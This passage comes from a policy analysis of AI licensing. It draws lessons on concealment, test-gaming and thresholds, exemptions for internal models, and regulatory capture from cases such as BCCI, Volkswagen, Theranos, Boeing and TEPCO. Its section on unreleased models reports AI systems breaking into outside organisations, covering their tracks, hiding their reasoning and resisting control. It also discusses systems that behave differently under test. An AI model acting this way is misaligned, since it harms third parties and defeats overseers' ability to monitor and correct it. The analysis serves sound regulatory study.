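Hiding aims and owners may be harder than this suggests. A nominee has to receive money, sign papers and keep quiet, and each of these creates evidence or expense. An authority that asks about aims and owners therefore makes bad aims harder to pursue, even if it believes some of the lies.

The evidence partly supports this. BCCI had to pay its nominees, protect them from losses and maintain secret agreements, and its loans eventually showed up in the auditors' report. *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips*, by Strohm and Shepard, describes an American case in which prosecutors allege that a California company made at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. The freight companies never paid for them, while firms in Hong Kong and China sent the California company money, including one payment of $1 million.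 Comparing the shipping records with the payments was enough to raise suspicion.

Megaspeed's public accounts would also have drawn an official's attention. Its assets rose from $32.9 million to almost $3 billion in a single year. Growth that fast is a good reason to visit a company, although it is not evidence of smuggling.

However, most of these traces appear only after the authority has granted the licence, and officials also need a reason to look for them and the power to demand records. Corrigan and colleagues report that CCAH's own share register listed the nominees as the true owners, so officials who inspected it would have found nothing wrong. Malay Mail's *Singapore fraud case* (2025) describes how an anonymous tip led police to investigate three men whom prosecutors accuse of deceiving server suppliers about who would receive the equipment.

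The extra expense may not deter many people either, because setting up a company costs very little and the rewards can be large. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

Known cases are also a poor guide to how often nominees succeed, because they leave out the nominees nobody found and the people who gave up because hiding looked too difficult or expensive. The objection is probably strongest for applicants who need to move a lot of money or equipment for years, as a developer of frontier models would, and weaker for an applicant like Aum, which bought fairly ordinary goods in modest quantities.

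### AI developers that announce their aims

Unlike BCCI, leading AI developers advertise the aim that worries their critics most. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence, and in October he set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Meta named its main AI group Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, called his new company Safe Superintelligence.

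Officials can therefore learn a good deal about these companies' aims from their announcements. The companies have little reason to hide their aims, because the law does not punish such aims and investors have rewarded them.

A law that banned the aim would change this. No AI licensing regime has yet tested such a ban, but judging from BCCI, it would probably reward developers for renaming what they do. Renaming would be easy because the names already vary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta writes of "personal superintelligence", Microsoft has a team working on "humanist superintelligence", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". They had no ban to avoid when they chose these terms, which don't all mean quite the same thing.

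The Sanders–Casar bill would limit what a developer could gain by renaming a system, since it defines superintelligence by what a system can do and also penalises attempts to get round the ban. A company that built a banned system would gain nothing in court by calling it an office assistant. But the developer would have to submit its plans before the system existed, when officials would have only the developer's description to go on. It could describe an automated AI researcher as a tool that helps engineers write and test code. That might be true, just as BCCI really did advise some of CCAH's investors, but it would omit that the system was meant to automate AI research.

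Investors would make it harder to keep up a false description. A company that wants tens of billions of dollars has to explain what it will do with the money. If it promises investors superintelligence and tells the authority that it is building a coding tool, either the investors or the authority can eventually show the other the documents. But investors who expect to profit from the hidden aim have good reason to keep quiet, and they may accept a private conversation instead of documents.

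Stock-market rules would add some pressure to disclose, because a listed company must tell shareholders about its business and main risks and can be sued for misleading them. But a developer could comply with a vague phrase such as "advanced general-purpose systems", and the rules did not stop Ranbaxy, which was listed throughout its fraud.

Recruitment may be a stronger check. Many leading researchers want to work on the most ambitious projects, and a large developer would struggle to attract hundreds of them without telling them what they would be building. Some would turn down the job and talk about the offer. A small group that hired only people it already knew would have less trouble keeping its aims secret.

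Employees also see what the company does with its computers, and some will tell outsiders if that differs from the licence application. This helps only if the authority can act on what they say. A tax agent investigating BCCI recalled asking a Federal Reserve official in December 1988 whether testimony from five or six former BCCI officials would be enough to make a case, and being told that it would not be enough without documents. The Federal Reserve official did not remember the agent mentioning that many witnesses.

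These pressures would probably stop a large developer from hiding a superintelligence project completely, but would do much less to stop it from describing the project in safer-sounding terms. A new company with a few wealthy backers could hide more. Officials could partly overcome such relabeling by asking what share of a developer's computing power is used to have AI systems improve other AI systems, who has lent the developer money and against what collateral, and who can replace its directors. The answers would mean much the same whatever the developer called its project, and officials could check them against its records.

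A developer's incentive to conceal its work would also depend on how the law treats a truthful answer. Under Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act, a developer could apparently disclose its work on recursive self-improvement and continue it, so it would have less reason to call the work something else.

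## Gaming: passing the test and staying below the threshold

A developer can also game a licensing rule without hiding its aims or owners, by meeting the letter of a test or threshold while defeating its purpose. It may design a system that does better in the official test than in use, or arrange its work to stay below the threshold for testing.

In fraud, by contrast, the applicant gives the authority false information, and in honest optimisation it gets a better result by making a better product. The boundaries can be hard to draw. Suppose a carmaker tunes an engine to burn very little fuel at the speeds used in the official test. This is honest optimisation if people often drive at those speeds, because it saves them fuel, but if they rarely do, it mostly improves the score. The engineers' work and the test result could be identical in both cases, so an official would need to know how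 people drive to tell them apart.

### How Volkswagen's diesels passed

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model in the United States. The application must include laboratory results, and it must describe and justify any feature that adjusts the emission controls according to speed, temperature or similar conditions. The EPA won't certify a car with a "defeat device", roughly a feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without a good reason.

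In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers while a driver follows a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice describes how the company exploited this. In 2006 its managers realised that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides, a harmful pollutant, and appeal to enough customers. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the published sequence. The emission controls worked properly during a test, but the software weakened them on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. When some engineers objected, a supervisor told them to carry on and, in effect, not to get caught.

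Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, also cheated with its larger engines, which cleaned their exhaust with a fluid carried in a tank. Using less fluid on the road allowed a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer intervals between services, so buyers also benefited somewhat from the cheating.

In 2012 some of the cars with smaller engines began to break down. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They had the software check the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests more reliably, because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to older cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

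Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, hired a team at West Virginia University. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on various routes. One Volkswagen exceeded the American standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

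Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory don't prove cheating. In WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017), Carder says he would not be surprised by road emissions three or four times the laboratory figure. A factor of 20, he says, indicates that the car is using a different strategy to control its emissions. But he could not have known from that gap alone whether the maker had agreed the strategy with regulators.

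Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. California's regulator ran its own tests, asked increasingly detailed questions, and refused to approve the larger engines for 2016 until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. In March 2015 Audi's staff told the regulator that the engines did not have it, and the regulator approved them the next day.

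Regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models with the smaller engine. That August a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his superiors and told Californian officials that some cars treated emissions differently during a test. Two weeks later the company admitted installing the defeat device. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the number of affected cars in the United States at about 590,000. Volkswagen agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and civil payments of $1.5 billion, in addition to earlier settlements worth billions of dollars.

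Volkswagen both gamed the EPA's test and committed fraud. Its cars passed the test as the EPA ran it, but its applications left out software that the company had to declare. An AI authority could likewise require developers to declare anything they know of that makes a model behave differently under test, which would make it easier to prosecute those who lie.

### Europe's official fuel figures

European carmakers found largely lawful ways to improve their results on the official fuel-use test. They paid the laboratories that ran the test, and the rules did not expressly forbid them to modify the cars they sent in. Press and industry accounts describe carmakers removing side mirrors and roof racks, taping over seams and over-inflating tyres.

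Until 2007 no European policy depended directly on the test result. The EU then announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, which follow from their fuel use. Several countries also began to base car taxes on the official figure.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured the gap between cars' official and actual fuel consumption for 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers. The records came from a Dutch fuel-card company and mostly covered drivers of company cars. Each time a driver filled up, the company recorded the amount of fuel and the driver typed in the car's mileage. The average purchase was 45 litres after 671 kilometres, or 6.7 litres per 100 kilometres. If the car's official figure was 5 litres per 100 kilometres, the gap would be 34 per cent.

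The average gap was about 12 per cent for cars released in the late 1990s and almost 55 per cent for those released in 2014. Most of the increase came after 2007, and all ten main brands showed it. About 65 per cent of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policies began was false.

Reynaert and Sallee did not observe the laboratory tests, so they infer gaming from when the gap between test results and fuel use on the road grew. Drivers of company cars may waste fuel because their employers pay for it, but that would explain a growing gap only if the habit got worse. The gap still grew after the researchers accounted for the season, the distance driven and the model or age of the car. Depending on the method, it was 34 to 46 percentage points larger for 2014 cars than for the earliest ones. Some of the increase may be borderline optimisation, such as technology that saves fuel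 on the road but saves more in the test.

The researchers also simulated who gained from gaming, using the Dutch car market of 2007. In their main case, a rule requires each maker to cut average emissions by 5 per cent, every maker complies entirely by gaming, and buyers believe the false figures. Buyers lose €17 per household because they choose the wrong cars, but gain €232 because makers don't have to change their prices to steer customers towards efficient models. That leaves buyers €215 better off than if makers had complied honestly. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), the published version, also concludes that buyers gain on balance.

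These sums leave out the harm from pollution, and average emissions are about 6 per cent higher than under honest compliance. The result also depends on the cost of compliance. If makers could have improved fuel economy very cheaply, gaming would cost buyers €375 per household, because they would miss out on cars that were cheaper to run.

Competition makes honesty harder. In the simulation, a carmaker that is the only one to game the rule raises its profits by 38 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if there is no rule. If all its competitors game the rule, an honest carmaker loses 16 per cent.

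An AI authority should be cautious about relying on customers to report gaming. If a developer gamed a safety test and released its model sooner or at a lower price, its customers might well be better off, while most of the danger fell on other people.

### Testing on the road

Regulators responded mainly by testing cars in conditions closer to normal use. ICCT (2014) gathered results from 15 diesel cars on 97 road trips and found that the cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. Most of the data came from members of a European Commission working group that was already planning a road test. Since 2017, new types of car have had to pass a road test before the EU approves them.

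A week after it accused Volkswagen, the US EPA announced that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. Its officials declined to tell manufacturers what the new tests would be, which made it hard for them to design cars that could detect the tests.

Road tests are less precise than laboratory tests because traffic, weather and drivers vary. Partly for this reason, the EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. A carmaker could also design a car around the range of temperatures and speeds the rules allow, though that range is much wider than a single fixed sequence.

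The EU adopted a more demanding laboratory test for fuel use and then required new cars to carry meters that record actual consumption. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars used about 20 per cent more fuel than their official figures. But plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure for carbon dioxide, mainly because owners charged them less often than was assumed in the test.

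An AI model's test scores may likewise understate what it can do. An authority could compare them with evidence from use, such as logs, incident reports and the work of outside researchers. This would be easiest for a model on public sale. The West Virginia team could get Volkswagens without the company's help, but nobody can test a model that exists only on its developer's computers unless the developer allows it.

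### Firms with 49 employees

Companies sometimes stay small enough to avoid a rule. Many French labour laws, including duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that firms bunch just below this threshold and that the number of firms drops sharply at 50 employees.

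Using data from 1995 to 2007, they estimated that the rules cost firms above the threshold as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would. They put the cost to the whole economy at about 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could have fallen freely in response. Even a modest extra cost can therefore change what size firms choose to be.

Some of the firms may have lied about their headcount, for example by reporting 49 employees when they had 52, instead of gaming the threshold by stopping hiring at 49. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found much less bunching in French payroll records than in tax returns, on which firms reported their own headcount.

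A developer close to an AI threshold would have similar choices. It could train a smaller model, misreport the size of a larger one, or pick whichever defensible way of counting operations gave the lowest total.

### What 10^26 operations measures

For most language models, the number of operations used in training is roughly

6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the words and parts of words in the training data. The six is made up of about two operations per weight to process each token and about four to work out how the weights should change. A model with a trillion weights trained on 16 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the RAISE Act's threshold of 10^26. Another trillion tokens would take it over.

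The amount of computing used to train a model is a useful measure because the developer can estimate it before training starts, data centres have their own records of large jobs, and models trained with more computing are generally more capable. But computing is only loosely linked to danger, and the link weakens over time.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation model in two years with an eighth of the operations, and would not need a licence. This need not be gaming, since developers would want to cut their computing costs even without the law.

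A specialised model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The count also excludes the computing a model uses after training. A developer can often get better work from the same model by letting it spend longer on a problem or by running many copies together.

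Bunching would be hard to detect in AI because so few developers train models of this size. The leading companies probably wouldn't stop at the threshold anyway. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took several times 10^26 operations to train, and a company that stayed below 10^26 would lose far more in performance than a licence was likely to cost. A smaller company whose model would be only slightly over the threshold would have more reason to avoid the licence. So might a company that had something to hide and could do what it wanted with a model just below the threshold.

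### The exemption that Theranos used

Theranos, a California start-up, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. A company normally needs FDA clearance or approval to sell a blood-testing device to other laboratories, but the FDA generally did not enforce this requirement for tests that a laboratory designed for its own use.

Theranos kept its device in its own laboratories and sold the test results, relying on an exemption from FDA review for tests that a laboratory develops and runs itself. From 2013, patients could give blood at some Walgreens pharmacies. The FDA had not reviewed most of the tests, and by late 2015 it had cleared only one, for herpes. The exemption made sense for a hospital laboratory that had developed a test for its own patients, but Theranos was selling to the public on a growing scale.

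Theranos's laboratories still needed certificates from another federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which checked how a laboratory worked but did not approve each new device in advance. The agency's inspectors found serious problems at the main laboratory in late 2015, after former employees had complained, and in 2016 Theranos withdrew two years of results from its device. In 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, but the company's use of the exemption was apparently lawful for most of the tests.

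The exemption has remained in place since Theranos closed. The FDA issued a rule in 2024 to phase it out, but a federal court struck the rule down the following year.

### Models that stay inside the company

A law that required a licence only for release would give AI developers a similar exemption. A developer could keep its best model inside the company and sell the software, research or designs the model produced. It might want to keep the model in-house anyway, because one of the most valuable uses of a very capable model is to help build the next one.

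The dangers of unreleased models became a public issue in 2026. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from two researchers at GovAI, a think tank, that companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off. One of them, Alan Chan, added that published safety tests may not reflect how the companies have used the models.

OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring it uses on public versions when they broke into three organisations. Companies can have a good reason to test without safeguards, because they want to learn what the model can do. But this means the model is most dangerous during testing, before any release licence would apply.

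In November 2026 the news site Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were concerned about models more powerful than any on sale, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. More than two dozen sources told Axios that some internal models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations, and that staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control in some tests. The employees are unnamed, so outsiders can't easily check these claims. But Anthropic's spokesperson agreed with the general point, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

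The American government also times its voluntary reviews to a model's release. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website says an executive order in June asked companies to give officials access to advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. A company might have been using the model for months by then.

### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have covered Hugging Face?

The definitions in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, illustrate how hard it is to write a rule that covers internal use, although the bill is not a licensing law. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after such an incident, and a company that defied the order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

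The bill covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing at market prices. A company has duties under it only if it offers such technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The condition about third parties is part of the definition of a company, not of a system, so a company that already sells one large model may have to be able to shut down its unreleased ones too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) instead takes the bill to cover only systems offered to third parties, which would exclude unreleased models.

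The bill would not cover a company with nothing on sale. Safe Superintelligence said when it started in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it could spend years working on very powerful models without being covered. The revenue condition may also leave a gap if "such technology" means a particular model, because a model that went on sale this year earned nothing last year. A company that replaced its models every year might then never meet the condition.

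The definition of an incident is a bigger problem. It covers a system that hides its actions from monitoring, resists shutdown or pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test in which OpenAI prompted its models to attack computer systems. One of the GovAI researchers says the models also tried to cover their tracks, which would fit the definition well without this exception.

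OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was part of a test and so didn't have to be reported. The government could reply that the test ended when the models reached another company's systems, especially since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment". The government's reading is more natural, but the wording doesn't settle the matter. The exclusion also gives companies a reason to describe ordinary internal work as testing.

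The sponsors, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, may not have had this case in mind when they drafted the definitions, because the copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. They introduced the bill two days after the disclosure, and Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presents it as a response.

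The department would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system every year, so it could extend them to cover companies that sell nothing. The bill gives it no similar instruction for the definition of an incident, so Congress would probably have to close that gap itself. At the end of November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the new Congress meets in January.

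### Other ways to decide who needs a licence

Lawmakers could base a licence on something other than release or the number of operations, but each alternative has its own gaps and costs.

| What triggers the licence | How a developer might avoid it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | Train just below the threshold | Includes large harmless models and misses small dangerous ones |
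| Market cost of the computing | Wait until computing is cheaper | Officials have to estimate the price |
| The company's total spending | Divide the work between separate companies | Misses a small company with a dangerous model |
| Dangerous abilities found in tests | Test less thoroughly | Nobody knows the answer until the model exists |
| Public release | Keep the model inside the company | Internal use goes unchecked |

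Spending is probably the hardest of these for a leading developer to disguise, because investors, suppliers and tax officials all see some of it. A licence triggered by spending could also cover the company's internal use of models. Lawmakers can block some of the easier ways to stay below a spending threshold. The Kill Switch Act counts the revenue of affiliated companies and prices computing at market rates, so a discount from an investor could not bring a company below $100 million. Dividing the work between independent companies is harder to prevent, but it is inconvenient for a developer that needs thousands of chips working together.

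The authority cares most about dangerous abilities, so a threshold based on them would require licences for the fewest harmless models. It would also make the need for a licence depend on the developer's own tests, and a developer that preferred not to find them could test less thoroughly. The authority could do the testing itself, but it would first have to know that the model existed.

A licence to build would cover models that never leave the company, but developers would have to know before training whether they needed one. In practice, that means basing the requirement on computing power or spending. Covering internal models therefore makes the law depend more on a threshold that developers can stay below. A lower threshold, such as ControlAI's 10^25 operations, would make staying just below it less useful, since the resulting model would usually be less capable. It would also require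 licences for many more projects, most of them harmless, and officials would have less time for each.

The authority could also have the power to require a licence from a developer below the threshold if it seemed dangerous or had clearly organised its work to avoid the rule. This would make gaming the threshold riskier. However, smaller companies could not be sure whether they needed a licence, and officials could use the power against companies they disliked. A published list of reasons for using the power and a right of appeal would reduce both problems but slow the authority down.

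Alternatively, the law could require a licence before a developer uses a new model for anything except testing. It would need a much tighter definition of testing than the Kill Switch Act's, perhaps with a time limit and a ban on connecting the model to the internet. Some safety research would slow down, because researchers often want to study a model while it does real work. Developers would also lose months of internal use, which they would resist strongly if their foreign competitors faced no such rule.

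## Capture: when the checker depends on the applicant

An applicant has little need to hide a danger or game a test if licensing officials would rather not find anything wrong. The officials may hope to work for the applicant later, rely on its engineers to explain the system, or have come to share its views. People often call this capture, but they also use the word for almost any decision that suits an industry, so it is hard to tell how common capture is.

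### Stigler's claim

The best-known version of the theory comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

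An industry could ask the government for cash instead, but new firms would then enter the market to claim a share. A rule that keeps new firms out avoids this problem. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new long-distance carriers since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to 15,900 in 1959, even as they carried far more freight. Voters put up with such rules because each of them loses only a little, and learning about the rules isn't worth the trouble. The industry gains a lot and can reward politicians with votes and campaign money.

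Licensing AI development would also control entry, so the theory predicts that the leading developers will want it. But Stigler's evidence on licensing was weak. He tested whether American states had licensed larger and more urban occupations earlier than others. The statistically significant results all supported him, but they were fewer than half of the total.

### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that researchers have been too quick to follow Stigler's later advice to infer a law's true purpose from who gained by it. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. Carpenter and Moss would require three things before calling a regulation captured. The researcher must say what the public interest was, in terms others could show to be wrong. Policy must have moved away from that interest and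 towards the industry's. The industry must also have intended the change and done enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Even some famous evidence fails this test. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. He predicted that it would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while doing very little, and that the older it got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board probably comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but even there they find the airlines' role hard to prove.

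Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the regulation. Stigler worried about industries that acquired rules to keep out competitors, but Carpenter and Moss think most recent complaints concern what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them.

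The hardest part of applying the test to AI is defining the public interest, since people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket using the aims Congress has written into law as the definition. That would work only if a licensing statute stated its aims fairly precisely.

### Money, information and outlook

Money can influence an authority through campaign contributions to the politicians who control its budget, or through the prospect of a well-paid job for an official. Companies can also threaten to sue or to complain to Congress. An official may then approve a doubtful application to avoid a fight, even without having received anything from the applicant.

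Capture can also happen through information, which is a less obvious route. An authority that needs the applicant's help to understand a system will mostly see the evidence the applicant chooses. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, the companies know much more than the officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

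Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook after years of working with its staff. The lawyer James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Rules against bribery don't prevent it, because the officials may sincerely believe they are protecting the public. Carpenter and Moss would count it as capture only if firms had deliberately promoted that outlook for their own benefit, since officials can also adopt an industry's view when it is correct.

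These routes need different remedies. A two-year ban on taking a job with an applicant might reduce the influence of money, but it would discourage some of the few people who understand frontier models from joining the authority, leaving it more dependent on developers for information.

### How an honest regulator can favour big companies

Large, established firms often get faster approvals than small ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean they have captured the regulator. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004), who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, shows mathematically that the same pattern can arise with a drug regulator that no company can influence.

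In the model, trial results arrive gradually, and the regulator keeps revising its estimate of how dangerous the drug is. A bad approval does lasting damage to the regulator's reputation, even if it later recalls the drug. The regulator therefore waits until the estimated danger is low enough that learning more is no longer worth the delay. It gains more by waiting when it is less certain about the drug.

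Some firms make safer drugs than others, and the regulator learns which ones from their earlier applications. Its uncertainty about a new firm, measured as a variance, is 1. For a firm with M approved drugs and no others under review, it is

1/(1 + M).

A firm with nine approved drugs therefore has a variance of one-tenth. The regulator has less to learn about such a firm, so it tends to approve the firm's next drug sooner. This can happen even if the firm's safety record is somewhat worse than average.

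The first drug for a disease also gets approved faster, because patients without a treatment press hard for one. A better drug that arrives later may wait longer, since fewer patients are desperate for it. Large firms can more easily afford to be first. They also suffer less from a delay, which might bankrupt a start-up with only one product.

An AI authority could behave the same way. If it approved OpenAI's tenth model in two months and a start-up's first in eight, that wouldn't prove that OpenAI had influenced it. Researchers would need to compare companies with similar numbers of past applications and look for evidence of what the companies had done to influence officials. The longer wait would still be unfair to the start-up, and Carpenter notes that real capture could add to an established company's advantage.

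### When the polluter pays the auditor

Some of the best evidence on checkers who depend on the firms they check comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there that could cause serious pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many breaches could expect to lose customers.

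*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the regulator. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, the experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

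Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers later repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the researchers' own checks showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as complying when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

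The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show exactly how much each change contributed. For example, random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, because a plant could still have bribed whichever auditor it got.

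Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest AI developers would also hire their own verifiers. A verifier might stay honest for fear of losing its licence, but one with only two or three clients would still be reluctant to offend any of them. Congress could have the Commerce Department assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers. Repeat checks would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could measure the smoke from a chimney again, because two competent testers may honestly disagree about whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

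### What Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the 737 MAX

American aircraft certification goes further than Gujarat's audits, because the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to approve designs on its behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated most of the certification plans for Boeing's 737 MAX in this way.

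The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS originally worked only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further, based on a single sensor that measured the plane's angle to the oncoming air. Faulty readings from that sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in all.

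Boeing had a strong commercial reason to play down MCAS. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX with a short computer course instead of expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. A US House committee that investigated the crashes found minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting where staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

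In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. The pilots learned in about November 2016 that MCAS now worked at low speed, but did not tell the group, which removed MCAS from its report on pilot training. The airlines' manuals didn't explain MCAS either. Boeing had told other FAA staff about the change while they were checking whether the plane was safe to fly, so the agency had information that one of its groups needed. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud, and prosecutors never charged the other.

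The House committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the company's staff who did the FAA's work. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they perceived potential undue pressure. Their position was much like that of Gujarat's auditors, although the pressure came from an employer instead of a client.

The case less clearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Congress had told the FAA to put safety first, and the aviation industry had lobbied for years for more delegation. In October 2018 the industry won a law that pushed the FAA to delegate further, but the FAA had already certified the MAX. A lack of staff also gave the agency an ordinary reason to delegate. The deception over training is better described as concealment from a regulator that had made itself easy to deceive.

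In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate important flight controls without a pilot's command. The law also requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, penalizes managers who interfere with them, and limits what the agency can delegate when a design has new and critical features. Congress kept delegation because the FAA would have needed years to replace Boeing's engineers. In 2024, after a panel blew off another MAX in flight, the head of the FAA told senators that the agency's oversight of Boeing's production had been too hands-off.

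An AI authority would face a similar shortage of experts. It could let developers' staff run routine tests and have its own officials review any new ability or training method. However, frontier models often change in important ways from one version to the next, so there might be little routine testing to delegate.

### Tokyo Electric and its regulator

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) gave Japan's nuclear regulator false inspection records. In August 2002 the regulator announced 29 suspected cases, from the late 1980s and the 1990s, of the company hiding or misreporting cracks and other faults at three power stations. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned. By April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

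Many of the cracks were probably harmless. But Japanese rules effectively required equipment to stay as good as new, and there was no agreed method for deciding when a reactor could safely run with a small crack, so reporting one could mean a long and expensive shutdown. In 2003 the government introduced a method for making that decision, which meant operators had less to lose by reporting cracks.

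The regulator was slow to act on a good source. An inspector who had worked at the plants for General Electric wrote to the government in July 2000, two years before the announcement. Officials revealed his identity to TEPCO and relied heavily on the company to investigate the claims. They may have thought that only TEPCO had the records, but their actions warned the company and discouraged other informants.

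After a tsunami cut off power to a TEPCO plant in Fukushima in March 2011 and three reactors melted down, Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which in 2012 blamed the disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cause a complete loss of power at the plant, but the regulators did not make the company prepare for it. TEPCO and the industry's trade association had resisted new rules because the rules might interrupt operations and help people who were suing to close plants. In the early 1990s, officials decided not to require protection against a long power cut, then asked the operators to write the justification.

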